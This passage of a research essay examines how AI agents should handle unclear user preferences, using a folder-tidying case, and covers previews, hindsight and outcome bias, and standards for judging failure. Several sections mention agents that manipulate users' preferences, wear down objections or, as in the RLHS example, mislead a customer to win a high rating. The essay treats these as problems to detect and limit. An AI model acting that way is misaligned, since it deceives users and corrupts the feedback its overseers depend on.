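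The false message about clients would break the fourth rule, and the archive of original drafts follows the fifth. The third rule deals most directly with an agent that wears down objections. It compares the user's preferences under the agent's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

θₜ is her preferences at time t, E is their expected value, and d measures the distance between the two. The agent must keep Δ below one limit at each step and the total of Δ across steps below another.

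Most of the difficulty is in specifying these terms. If the baseline is no agent at all, even an honest agent that merges the drafts without comment may exceed the limit, because losing the initials can itself make the user value them more. If the baseline is a human assistant, the limit depends on how persuasive that assistant would have been. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies with the setting, and that leaving people alone is a poor baseline where their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure distance and where to set the limits. The agent also can't observe θ directly, and would have to estimate it from the same kinds of evidence that make constructed preferences hard to identify.

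Another problem with the formula is that opposite influences can cancel out, because it compares expected values. Suppose a user would rate the importance of credit at 5 out of 10 without the agent, and the agent is equally likely to push her to 2 or 8. The expected value is still 5, so Δ is zero even though the agent is certain to change her mind. Comparing how likely each rating is with and without the agent would fix this.

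The second rule, that the user should endorse the result when she looks back, has a different weakness. The more successfully an agent has changed her standards, the more readily she will endorse what it did. Kanwal and Tran's third rule, a limit on influence, is meant to rule out such cases, so the second rule is reliable only if the third works. They present the proposal as a sketch and have not tested it.

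Developers could look for the problem without measuring θ. On a random tenth of tasks, the agent would do its usual work but send only a plain list of its changes. If users objected to those results much more often than to the others, the agent's usual messages would be preventing some objections. Someone would then have to read those messages to find out whether the agent had informed users or merely persuaded them not to object.

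## Trials of previews, prototypes and dry runs

An agent that can't infer what the user wants can show her what it intends to do and let her object before anything changes. It has several ways to do this, and they bring out different objections:

| What the agent shows | In the folder case | Objections it can bring out | Objections it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of steps | "Merge the drafts, rename the files, archive the originals" | To an action, such as moving a file that a colleague is still editing | To consequences the user must work out, such as the missing initials |
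| Description of the result | "One file per document, with no authors in the file names" | To any consequence it mentions | To anything the agent left out |
| Picture of the result | A mock-up of the folder window | To visible features nobody thought to mention, such as the order of the files | To changes inside the files |
| Working copy from a dry run | A duplicate of the folder after the merge | To problems in use, such as colleagues' comments missing from the merged proposal | To anything that takes weeks or other people's reactions to discover |

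When an agent describes a result in words, it chooses which consequences to mention, and it probably won't mention the initials if it didn't realise they mattered. A mock-up of the folder depends less on the agent's judgement because it has to show some file names, so the user may notice that they contain no initials. She may also glance at three tidy names and approve them without noticing.

Even a working copy leaves out some of what she will later react to. She may not miss the initials showing who wrote each paragraph until spring, when she wants to ask a writer about one. Or she may object only after a junior colleague tells her he was hurt. She could send him the copy first, but that takes his time as well as hers. The agent also can't rehearse every step. If the task included emailing the client, a dry run could show her the email but not the client's reply.

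### Prototypes and specifications in software

Software developers have long had a similar problem, because a program can do everything the customer asked for and still disappoint her. They can write a *specification*, a document setting out what the program must do, or build a *prototype*, a rough version that people can try. A specification is much like a description of the result, and a prototype is closer to a dry run.

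Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two in an early experiment. Seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles had ten weeks to write the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote specifications first. The other three built a prototype and showed it to the course leaders in the fifth week. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the average results, with the finished programs rated from 0 to 10:

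| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

Both groups had almost the same total ratings, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and did 45% less work. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but did less and had weaker protection against crashes.

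In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of such studies, Kwan and Berry describe one likely reason for the difference in size. Specifying teams would call a proposed feature "just another sentence in the spec", while prototyping teams would add it only if there was time. A user reading a description of the folder could just as easily ask the agent to keep the initials, add dates and list every author, without seeing how long the file names would become.

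Seven teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and the prototyping teams had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36. Around 70% of the code was for the user interface, which people can judge best by trying it. The course leaders who commented on the prototypes also rated the finished programs, so the prototyping teams may have learned what their raters liked. That would favour prototypes, but it wouldn't show whether the course leaders already had those tastes or acquired them while trying the prototypes.

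In 1990, two teams at Aalborg University in Denmark combined specifications with prototypes and scored higher on all four measures than the teams in Los Angeles. They also had better tools, and two of the three raters had supervised them. Mathiassen and colleagues say these and other differences make the two sets of scores difficult to compare. Another early comparison, *An assessment of the prototyping approach to information systems development*, found that prototyping made communication easier. That finding doesn't show whether customers formed new preferences, because easier communication could also bring out preferences they already had.

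Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that both methods may work mainly because developers think carefully about the problem twice. Previews could likewise work mainly by making users think again about what they want. A user who pauses for a minute before the agent starts might remember a requirement without seeing a preview, so a fair trial would compare a preview with a pause of the same length.

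A written description can also bring out much of what a customer wants if the customer reads it closely. Kwan and Berry describe a project to build a drawing program in which Berry, the customer, had the developer write the user's manual before the program. She had planned two months for the requirements but spent nearly five and produced 11 versions of the manual. Some of the revisions were extensive, which suggests that she and Berry had misunderstood each other badly. The programming then went so quickly that she still finished on time. Berry had used earlier prototypes of the program and knew what he wanted, so the manuals probably brought out preferences he already held.

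Customers of a new program usually know less than Berry did. Boehm (2000) writes in *Spiral Development* that people generally answer, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it," when developers ask what screen layout they need. This answer doesn't establish when the preference began. The word "know" suggests that they will recognise something they already wanted, but people who formed the preference on seeing the screen could use the same word.

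Boehm also describes a prototype that removed an objection. In the early 1980s, a large government organisation ordered an information system for more than a thousand users from a company called TRW. Relying largely on user surveys, the two agreed on a response time of less than a second, which brought the estimated cost to nearly $100 million. They then tested a prototype and found that four seconds would satisfy users 90% of the time. Allowing four seconds cut the development cost to $30 million.

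A trial can correct a preference that people overstated in a survey, much as people in the forecasting studies overestimated how badly a setback would affect them. But people in a short trial might underestimate how irritating a four-second wait becomes after months of daily use.

### Agents that show their plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when they can see its plan. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency and arranging a trip. The agent, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

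Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% in each group trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. For example, the plan for buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. At least 80% of these participants trusted this plan. To spot the problem, they had to remember the one-action limit from the tutorial and work out what would happen. Similarly, the user would have to work out from "merge the drafts" that the initials will disappear.

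He et al. counted all trust in flawed plans as misplaced, which seems too strict. In a task about paying off a credit card, the flawed plan still led to the right result more than 70% of the time when people left it alone.

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes slightly improved the currency plan but, on average, made all three correct plans worse. For example, one task was to set an alarm for weekday mornings and move Thursday's to the evening. The agent got this right for 89% to 95% of people who could not edit the plan, but for only 75% to 82% of those who could. The unfamiliar format probably caused some of the damage. The edit buttons may also have encouraged people to look for something to change. Those who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

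Checking the agent's actions was more useful in a task about a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found this mistake in the plan, which didn't specify the itinerary. When the agent acted without checks, it arranged a correct trip for only 3% to 6% of people, compared with 22% to 23% when people checked each action. More than three-quarters of those who checked the actions still ended up with a wrong trip.

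These results are better evidence about whether people catch mistakes than about whether they discover preferences. The participants hadn't written the requests they worked from, each request had a correct answer, and none of the participants was planning a real trip to Japan. Someone planning her own holiday might study the itinerary more closely and object to an early start that her request never mentioned.

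*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 80 people. They approved somewhat fewer unsafe actions when the screen grouped the evidence by consequence instead of listing it in time order, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Designers already consider previews when they build agents. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Liang, Barik and colleagues reviewed 11 agents that operate websites and apps, and made "task previews" one of five themes in their first list of design considerations. They later checked a revised list with 20 people who booked holiday rentals or shopped online through a researcher posing as an agent. They wanted to see whether the list covered what mattered to users, and did not test whether a preview brings out objections.

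An agent could also show the user which standards it will apply. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet, and in some runs asked for special attention to long-term growth. In the growth reports that named a stronger company, the agent built on an OpenAI model weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the agent built on an Anthropic model went by the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the user meant by her priority.

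Sharma and Suchdev suggest letting users see and adjust these criteria, though they have not tested the idea. Users who reviewed the criteria before the research began could catch an interpretation they disliked. But a user who approves "pace of growth" might still change her mind when she reads the report, just as the dietitians revised their own criteria after reading AI answers.

### How a preview can change the answer

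When an agent shows a preview, it asks the user whether the planned result is acceptable, even if she only has to click "OK". A preview is therefore a form of elicitation, and her answer can depend on how the agent presents the result.

If she has no settled view, she might reject a preview that opens with the missing initials but accept one that opens with the client's convenience. The agent should mention both, but it has to put one first.

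The agent also has to decide what to show beside the result. The missing initials will stand out more if the mock-up appears next to the current folder. On the first day she will still remember the old folder, so her response to the two together may better predict her first reaction. Months later she will see only the new folder, so showing her the mock-up alone may be a better test of what she will think by then.

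A user may also approve a preview and later change her mind, either because she was rushing to a meeting when she approved it or because the last 20 previews were fine and she had stopped reading them.

False objections, in which a user rejects a preview of something she would have been content with, are harder to find. When she objects, the agent changes the plan, so nobody learns how she would have reacted to the original result. Researchers could estimate the number by randomly assigning similar users to see either a preview or only the finished folder. Suppose 30% object to the preview and 20% object to the folder. Unless the gap is due to chance, at least a third of the people who objected to the preview would have accepted the result.

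The true share could be higher, because the preview may also fail to reveal some objections that users would raise later. To find out, researchers would have to carry out the original plan for a few of the users who rejected it, using copies of their folders and warning them that this might happen. They could also give two groups the same facts in different words to see how much the wording matters.

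### Whether approval binds the user

Suppose the user approved a preview stating that the initials would disappear, but objects when she opens the folder. Her approval allowed the agent to merge the drafts, but it doesn't oblige her to keep the result.

Printers have a similar arrangement with customers. If a customer approves a proof of her wedding invitations and then decides that she dislikes the typeface, she can still change it, but the printer will usually charge her for the reprint. Approval matters less in the folder case, where the agent can restore the drafts in seconds, than it would if the agent had spent the user's money or other people had started to rely on the new files.

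What she approved also depends on what the preview showed. If she approved "merge the drafts", she accepted a step, perhaps without realising what it would do to the initials. The participants who trusted the currency plan had not agreed to lose half of their transactions. Her approval cannot settle the matter for her colleagues, who have their own interest in credit and never saw the preview.

Approval is also evidence about what she wanted. If she read that the initials would disappear and didn't object, her later claim that she always wanted them visible is less likely to be true. It could still be true, because the swapped-choice studies found that people sometimes notice a problem and say nothing. She might also dislike the finished folder but say nothing because she has already approved it, much as one EvalGen participant gave a list a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades.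 Her silence after an approval is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction than it seems.

### Comparing the costs

Whether a preview is worth the user's time depends on how likely she is to object and how hard the work is to undo. In the following invented example, all costs are in minutes of her time. The expected cost of showing her something before acting is:

C = t + q(1 − d)U + (1 − q)fF

The chance that she would object to the finished folder is q, which we set at 30%. She spends t minutes looking at what the agent shows her. If she would object to the finished folder, d is the chance that she objects in advance. If she doesn't, she objects later and spends U minutes getting the work undone. If she would have been content with the folder, f is the chance that she objects to the preview anyway. She loses F minutes to that false objection, which we set at 6 because she has to keep searching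 through a cluttered folder.

| | Time to look (t) | Real objections brought out (d) | False objections (f) | Cost if undoing takes 2 minutes | Cost if undoing takes 10 minutes | Cost if undoing takes 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 36.0 |
| One-sentence description | 0.5 | 40% | 5% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| Picture | 1 | 60% | 10% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 15.8 |
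| Dry run | 4 | 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

For example, if undoing takes 10 minutes, the total time for the description is 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 10) + (0.7 × 0.05 × 6), or about 2.5 minutes.

Undoing might take 2 minutes if the originals are in an archive and she notices the change straight away. It might take 10 if she has to explain what she wants and check the restored files, or 120 if the agent deleted the originals and she must ask four colleagues for their drafts. With these numbers, acting at once takes the least time overall if undoing takes less than about 6 minutes. The description takes the least time overall if undoing takes about 6 to 12 minutes, the picture if it takes about 12 to 33, and the dry run if it takes longer.

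In this example, keeping the originals saves more time than any preview. Without them, a dry run lowers the expected time lost from 36 minutes to 8. But if the agent keeps the originals and undoing takes 10 minutes, it can act at once and lose an expected 3 minutes.

The best wording also depends on how hard the work is to undo. Suppose the agent stresses what the user would lose ("Your colleagues' names will disappear"), which brings out 80% of real objections but makes 40% of the other users object. If undoing the work takes 10 minutes, users lose about 2.8 minutes on average, slightly more than with the neutral description. If undoing it takes 120 minutes, they lose about 9.4 minutes, compared with 22.3 with the neutral description. An agent that is about to delete something therefore has a good reason to stress what the user could lose, even though some users who would have been happy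 with the result will object.

The formula treats q as fixed, so it works best for held and implied preferences. A preview that helps form her preference can change whether she would object to the finished folder. A description that dwells on the initials could make her care about them for months, and an attractive mock-up could make her like the bare folder before she gets it. In either case, the agent can't estimate d and f once and reuse them for a differently worded preview.

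It also covers only one folder. If the agent showed her a half-minute preview for each of 20 small tasks a day, she would spend ten minutes on previews and would probably soon stop reading them. The agent could instead preview the first folder of a given kind, and after that only results that would differ from what she has already accepted or would be hard to undo.

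## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

Some users will object no matter how carefully an agent previews its work. The user, or a developer reading the logs, then has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. That person usually knows about the objection already, which can distort their judgment in two ways.

Suppose the evidence in the folder supported a 30% chance that the user would object to the merge. A reviewer who hears the complaint and concludes that an objection had been 60% likely shows hindsight bias, overestimating how predictable the objection was. Another reviewer accepts the 30% figure but still rates the decision to merge lower than if the user had been pleased. This is *outcome bias*, rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even though the decider had the same information either way. Outcome bias can occur even when the reviewer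 has every probability right.

### How likely an outcome seems afterwards

The standard experiment on hindsight dates from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff had students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the background. Others also read that one of four possible outcomes had happened, and the stated outcome was false for three of every four such groups. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

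In one group, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the outcome. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

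Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A reviewer who knows about the folder complaint may likewise see a comment in the slide deck asking for credit as an obvious warning, although to the agent it was one comment among many.

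Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Students who tried to guess what uninformed students had said gave estimates that were 8.7 points too high. So a reviewer who sincerely tries to ignore the complaint may still overestimate what the agent could have known.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed to replicate Fischhoff's result. An online atlas of replications lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, including another failure, from 2024. Both failed attempts also examined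 depressive symptoms, so they may be related and provide less evidence than two independent failures. Still, the size of the effect is less certain than the original averages suggest.

### Rating a decision by its luck

To study outcome bias separately, researchers have to tell people the probabilities. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with heart trouble who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Depending on the version, he or his physician decided to go ahead, and he then recovered or died. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct.

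Each student saw both outcomes at different points in the list, and many said they had simply repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. They found a large effect:

| Who decided | Outcome | Average rating in the original study | Average rating in the repeat |
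|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | Death | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Death | 0.75 | 0.90 |

People might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something, so Baron and Hershey also used bets, where the students knew the odds and nothing could be hidden. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision higher if they learned that he would have lost the gamble.

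In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them and that each would win $20 for a red card. An ordinary deck was half red, and a "mystery deck" had an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. So the classmate who lost the first draw had made the better second choice. Even so, 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and one became less willing. Three became more willing to let the loser choose again, and 12 became less willing.

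Most people Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, most people thought they should, so many low ratings may reflect a belief that ratings should take the outcome into account. The 44 people in the replication who said that outcomes should not count still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. But they gave that opinion after learning the outcome, and the outcome also influenced how much people thought outcomes should matter. This subgroup is therefore weaker evidence than the full comparison.

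The folder user's reviewers could make the same mistake. If the agent correctly estimated a 30% chance of an objection and had good reasons to accept that risk, the objection does not make its decision worse. A reviewer might still criticise it for "gambling" with her colleagues' credit, but praise another agent that took the same risk and whose user didn't object.

### The same precaution before and after a flood

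Courts often have to judge a precaution after the harm it might have prevented. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group, at an imagined hearing before any flood, whether a city should pay to protect a riverside property from flooding. Another group considered parallel evidence at an imagined trial after the property had flooded, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

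About three quarters of the people at the hearing thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. A majority at the trial found the decision to go without it negligent, and they also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. The verdict probably reflects both hindsight bias and outcome bias, because the experiment didn't give participants a fixed probability. Sympathy may have contributed too, since only the trial involved an owner whose property had flooded.

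An agent that skips a preview is in a position similar to the city's. Beforehand, a reviewer might agree that asking about every changed file name would waste the user's time. After the user complains about the initials, the same reviewer may wonder why the agent did not take ten seconds to ask one question. But a fair comparison includes every question the agent would have asked under the same policy, most of which would have been unnecessary.

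### Warnings and other remedies

Warning people about these biases does little to reduce them. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome reduced the average error from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group a version of the trial designed to counter hindsight, and it made no significant difference. Some of Baron and Hershey's students said they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings showed that they had not.

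Other remedies have had more success. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave their ratings. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, also note that methods of reducing bias have worked in various areas. But emphasising intentions is awkward with an AI agent, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its behaviour. It is safer for a reviewer to look first at the options and information the agent had.

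A more dependable safeguard is to collect the judgment before the reviewer learns the outcome, so that the reviewer, like Fischhoff's uninformed students, has no outcome to ignore. A reviewer could read the request, the files and the proposed merge, estimate the chance that the user would object, and only then learn how the user reacted. Reviewers would also need to see tasks that pleased their users, because a reviewer who is sent only tasks that drew complaints can guess the outcome of each one.

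Hindsight bias can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. If the complaint seems obvious afterward, a developer may tell the agent to "pay more attention to credit" when the agent could not have predicted that credit mattered here and should have asked. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, treats underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

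### Which AI adviser people correct

When several agents share a job, a user who dislikes the result also has to work out which agent to correct. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval game. Players had five aircraft to divide between attack and defence over seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and the other recommended how many to use for attack. Players saw their final score only at the end.

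Scores depended mostly on when players sent out aircraft to defend, and players did best when they sent them late and gradually. The defence adviser recommended an earlier, more concentrated response. After a bad round, players who had attacked early often delayed their attack in the next round but kept their approach to defence. They made this change much less often after a good round. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the process.

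The evidence for this is indirect. Nobody randomly assigned good and bad scores, and some rounds were harder than others, so a player might have lost because the round was hard, not because the strategy was bad. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in play, but a player who held back attackers may have been trying to save aircraft for defence. An experiment on outcome bias would show everyone the same advice and the same decision, then randomly vary whether the round ended well.

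A similar experiment could use the folder, with every participant reading the same request and the same account of the merge. The researchers would tell some participants that the user was pleased, some that she objected, and some nothing about her reaction. If they asked everyone to estimate the chance of an objection, the differences between groups would measure hindsight bias. If they told everyone that the chance was 30% and asked them to rate the decision, the differences would measure outcome bias.

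### Lessons an agent writes after bad luck

Agents can also learn too much from one outcome. Some keep written lessons from earlier tasks and read them before later ones. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a chance failure can affect later tasks through these lessons. In each of 256 simulated tasks, a model could use either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

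Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent sensibly chose the better tool, then assigned the run either a success or a one-off error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model received the lesson, the full log and the previous result, and chose a tool for the next run. Other sessions instead received an irrelevant note or the lesson written after the opposite outcome.

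After a chance failure, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs on average if they had read the lesson about that failure, but in only 0.4% if they had read an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. They saw the same log and the same reported failure either way. The effect varied widely between models. After reading the failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

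The effect was about 18 percentage points in tasks whose log had no statement that failures were independent, and 4 points in tasks whose log had one. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault, so only the smaller figure clearly measures a mistake. The lesson also had little effect when the model read it after a success, so it seems to matter in combination with the news of a failure. A lucky success with the worse tool had no detectable effect of this kind.

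Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and inviting the model to say if nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%, though it is unclear which of these two features helped. Neither change worked for every model.

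An agent that writes "never merge drafts" after the folder complaint could make a similar mistake, but a complaint is usually more informative than a random tool error. The models had hundreds of earlier runs to weigh against one failure, while the agent may know almost nothing else about what this user thinks of initials. A good lesson would record what happened without making it a rule: "She objected when a merge hid who wrote the drafts. She had not mentioned this before. Ask next time."

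### Three standards of failure

Whether the folder result was a failure depends on which standard the reviewer applies:

- **Rejection:** the result failed if the user rejects it.
- **Foreseeability:** the agent failed if it could have foreseen the rejection from what it had.
- **Procedure:** the agent failed if it did not follow a sound procedure for asking or showing.

The rejection standard is the easiest to apply, since nobody has to reconstruct what the user wanted earlier. But an agent can fail this standard by not satisfying a preference that did not exist when it acted. The standard also favours an agent that persuades users not to complain.

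American law has a detailed version of the foreseeability standard for people who act on behalf of others. Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006, defines when an agent has *actual authority*. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives "when the agent determines how to act".

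If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, including the circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of their users, not as legal agents, so the rule applies to AI agents only by analogy.

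If the agent had read a message from the user saying that the drafts should stay in view so that the junior colleague's work would show, it would have known that "tidy" didn't include merging them, and doing so would have exceeded its authority. Without such a message, a reasonable assistant could take "tidy" before a client meeting to allow merging the files, especially if the originals were archived. The user's objection an hour later would not change that, because the rule applies to the moment when the agent decided.

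Under the legal rule, an action can also be authorised even when the agent could predict that the user would object. An agent might foresee that the user will be briefly annoyed by the bare folder but have good evidence that she wants it for the client. This would be a failure under a strict foreseeability standard, but the legal rule depends on what she wanted done. Authorised work can still be done badly, as when an assistant has permission to merge the files but merges them carelessly.

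The foreseeability standard is especially vulnerable to hindsight bias because reviewers have to estimate what the agent could have known. It can also favor agents that don't look for information, since an agent that never opens the slide deck can't foresee what it would have learned only from the comments. The standard should therefore cover anything the agent could have found with reasonable effort and permission, as well as what it read.

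An agent meets the procedure standard if it dealt sensibly with what it did not know. For the folder, this might mean checking for obvious signs of what the user wanted, keeping the originals, making the plan available, saying what had changed, and asking first if the work is hard to undo. An agent could satisfy a badly written version of this standard by sending a 40-line preview that nobody reads, so developers also need to check whether the procedure brings out objections.

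The three standards give different answers in the four histories. The table assumes that the agent kept the originals and that restoring them takes a couple of minutes:

| History | Rejection standard | Foreseeability standard | Procedure standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Failure | Failure if she left a sign the agent could have found; probably not otherwise | Failure if it found such a sign and neither kept the initials nor asked |
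| Implied | Failure | Possible failure if it could see how carefully she credits people elsewhere | Doubtful if it had noticed that care, since one line about the initials would have been enough |
| Constructed | Failure | No failure to find an existing wish, though it might have predicted her reaction | No failure |
| Misremembered | Failure | Probably no failure, because her remark about an "embarrassing mess" favoured tidying | No failure |

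If two users leave identical folders and instructions, and only one privately wants the drafts visible, the agent cannot tell which one and has the same reasons to act either way. The foreseeability and procedure standards should therefore lead to the same verdict in both cases, even if one user objects and the other is delighted.

### Blame and the duty to undo

The agent should restore the drafts whether or not its original decision was a mistake, because the user now wants them visible. Restoring them need not be an admission of error, just as a waiter may replace a dish that was prepared correctly.

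Blame matters more when someone has to pay to fix the result. If restoring the drafts would take two hours of four colleagues' time, the user and the agent's developer may disagree about who should pay for that time. The developer has a weak case if the agent ignored a clear message, but the user weakens her case if she approved a preview that clearly mentioned the initials.

Whether the agent should change its behaviour is also a separate question. If the user constructed her preference when she saw the bare folder, the agent may have interpreted her request correctly, but it should still remember her reaction and ask about the next folder. If it deleted the only copy of the budget and she happened not to need it, she may have no complaint, but the agent should still stop deleting such files.

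### The case for judging by results

*RLHS* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, makes a strong argument for giving later judgments more weight. It argues that when people rate advice before they know its consequences, their ratings can train an AI system to please them at their own expense. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the system can influence that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant might earn a high rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, and she might find out only after buying it.

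Their method shows raters a plausible simulated outcome before asking for feedback. They tested it on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and report that it did substantially better than ordinary training with human feedback, in experiments and in evaluations by people. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the method can help even if the AI system simulates the outcomes itself, because raters no longer rely on the prediction that the system's advice encouraged them to make.

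The rater did not know that the television lacked a feature that would have mattered to her before she bought it, so learning this later corrects a mistake. The folder user's reaction may be different, because she could know every relevant fact and still feel the loss more strongly on the first afternoon. *RLHS* supports waiting for consequences before judging a decision, but it does not show that later preferences are always more authentic.

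Simulated outcomes could introduce outcome bias too, because raters who see one unlucky result of good advice may mark the advice down unfairly. Averaging ratings over many simulations would reduce the problem. In Aiyer and colleagues' heart case, for example, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. If raters saw deaths in 8% of simulations, the average would be (0.92 × 1.81) + (0.08 × 0.45), or about 1.70, which would reflect the risk of death without letting a single death determine the score.

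Outcomes are also fair evidence when reviewers don't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that without other information, a bad result is a reasonable initial sign of a bad decision, especially if decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. An agent's developer may have such a motive, and the agent's account of its reasons may be wrong. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to the agent's record than to its explanation.

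Repeated outcomes are better evidence than a single one. Suppose an agent estimates a 10% chance of an objection each time it merges drafts, and 30 of 100 different users object. If its estimate were right and the users reacted independently, fewer than one in a million groups of 100 users would produce that many objections. The agent is clearly underestimating the risk, even though no single objection proves it. Fischhoff similarly concedes that someone who has seen several nearly identical conflicts can properly revise the odds after seeing how another one ends.

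### Better informed or only later

The user's later judgment deserves more weight if she has learned something relevant since she wrote "tidy". For example, after two months of losing time looking for authors, she might have learned something about her own work that she could hardly have learned from a preview.

If a user's judgment changes only because the loss has become more noticeable or her mood has shifted, her feelings still matter, but they do not show that her earlier judgment was mistaken.

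Researchers could test the difference by telling similar users the new fact, such as that clients often ask who wrote each document, without showing them the finished folder. If these users want the initials as often as people who have seen the folder, the fact probably explains the objection. If not, seeing the folder adds something. That could be useful knowledge about how the loss feels or just a brief reaction, so the researchers would need to ask again a few weeks later.

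Someone can be better informed and biased at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur. After people learned new facts, they recalled their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but their estimates for new items also improved. So the user may be right that the folder needs initials but wrong that the agent should have known. Her better judgment is a reason to restore the drafts and do the next folder differently, but it is weak evidence of what the agent could have foreseen.

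### What an evaluation should record

A test that records only whether the user accepted the folder can apply only the rejection standard. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue more generally that a pass or fail grade leaves out too much about how an agent reached its result. They recommend keeping the agent's inputs, each step it took, its output, and the information and rules used for grading. In one study they cite, software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that had passed an automated test.

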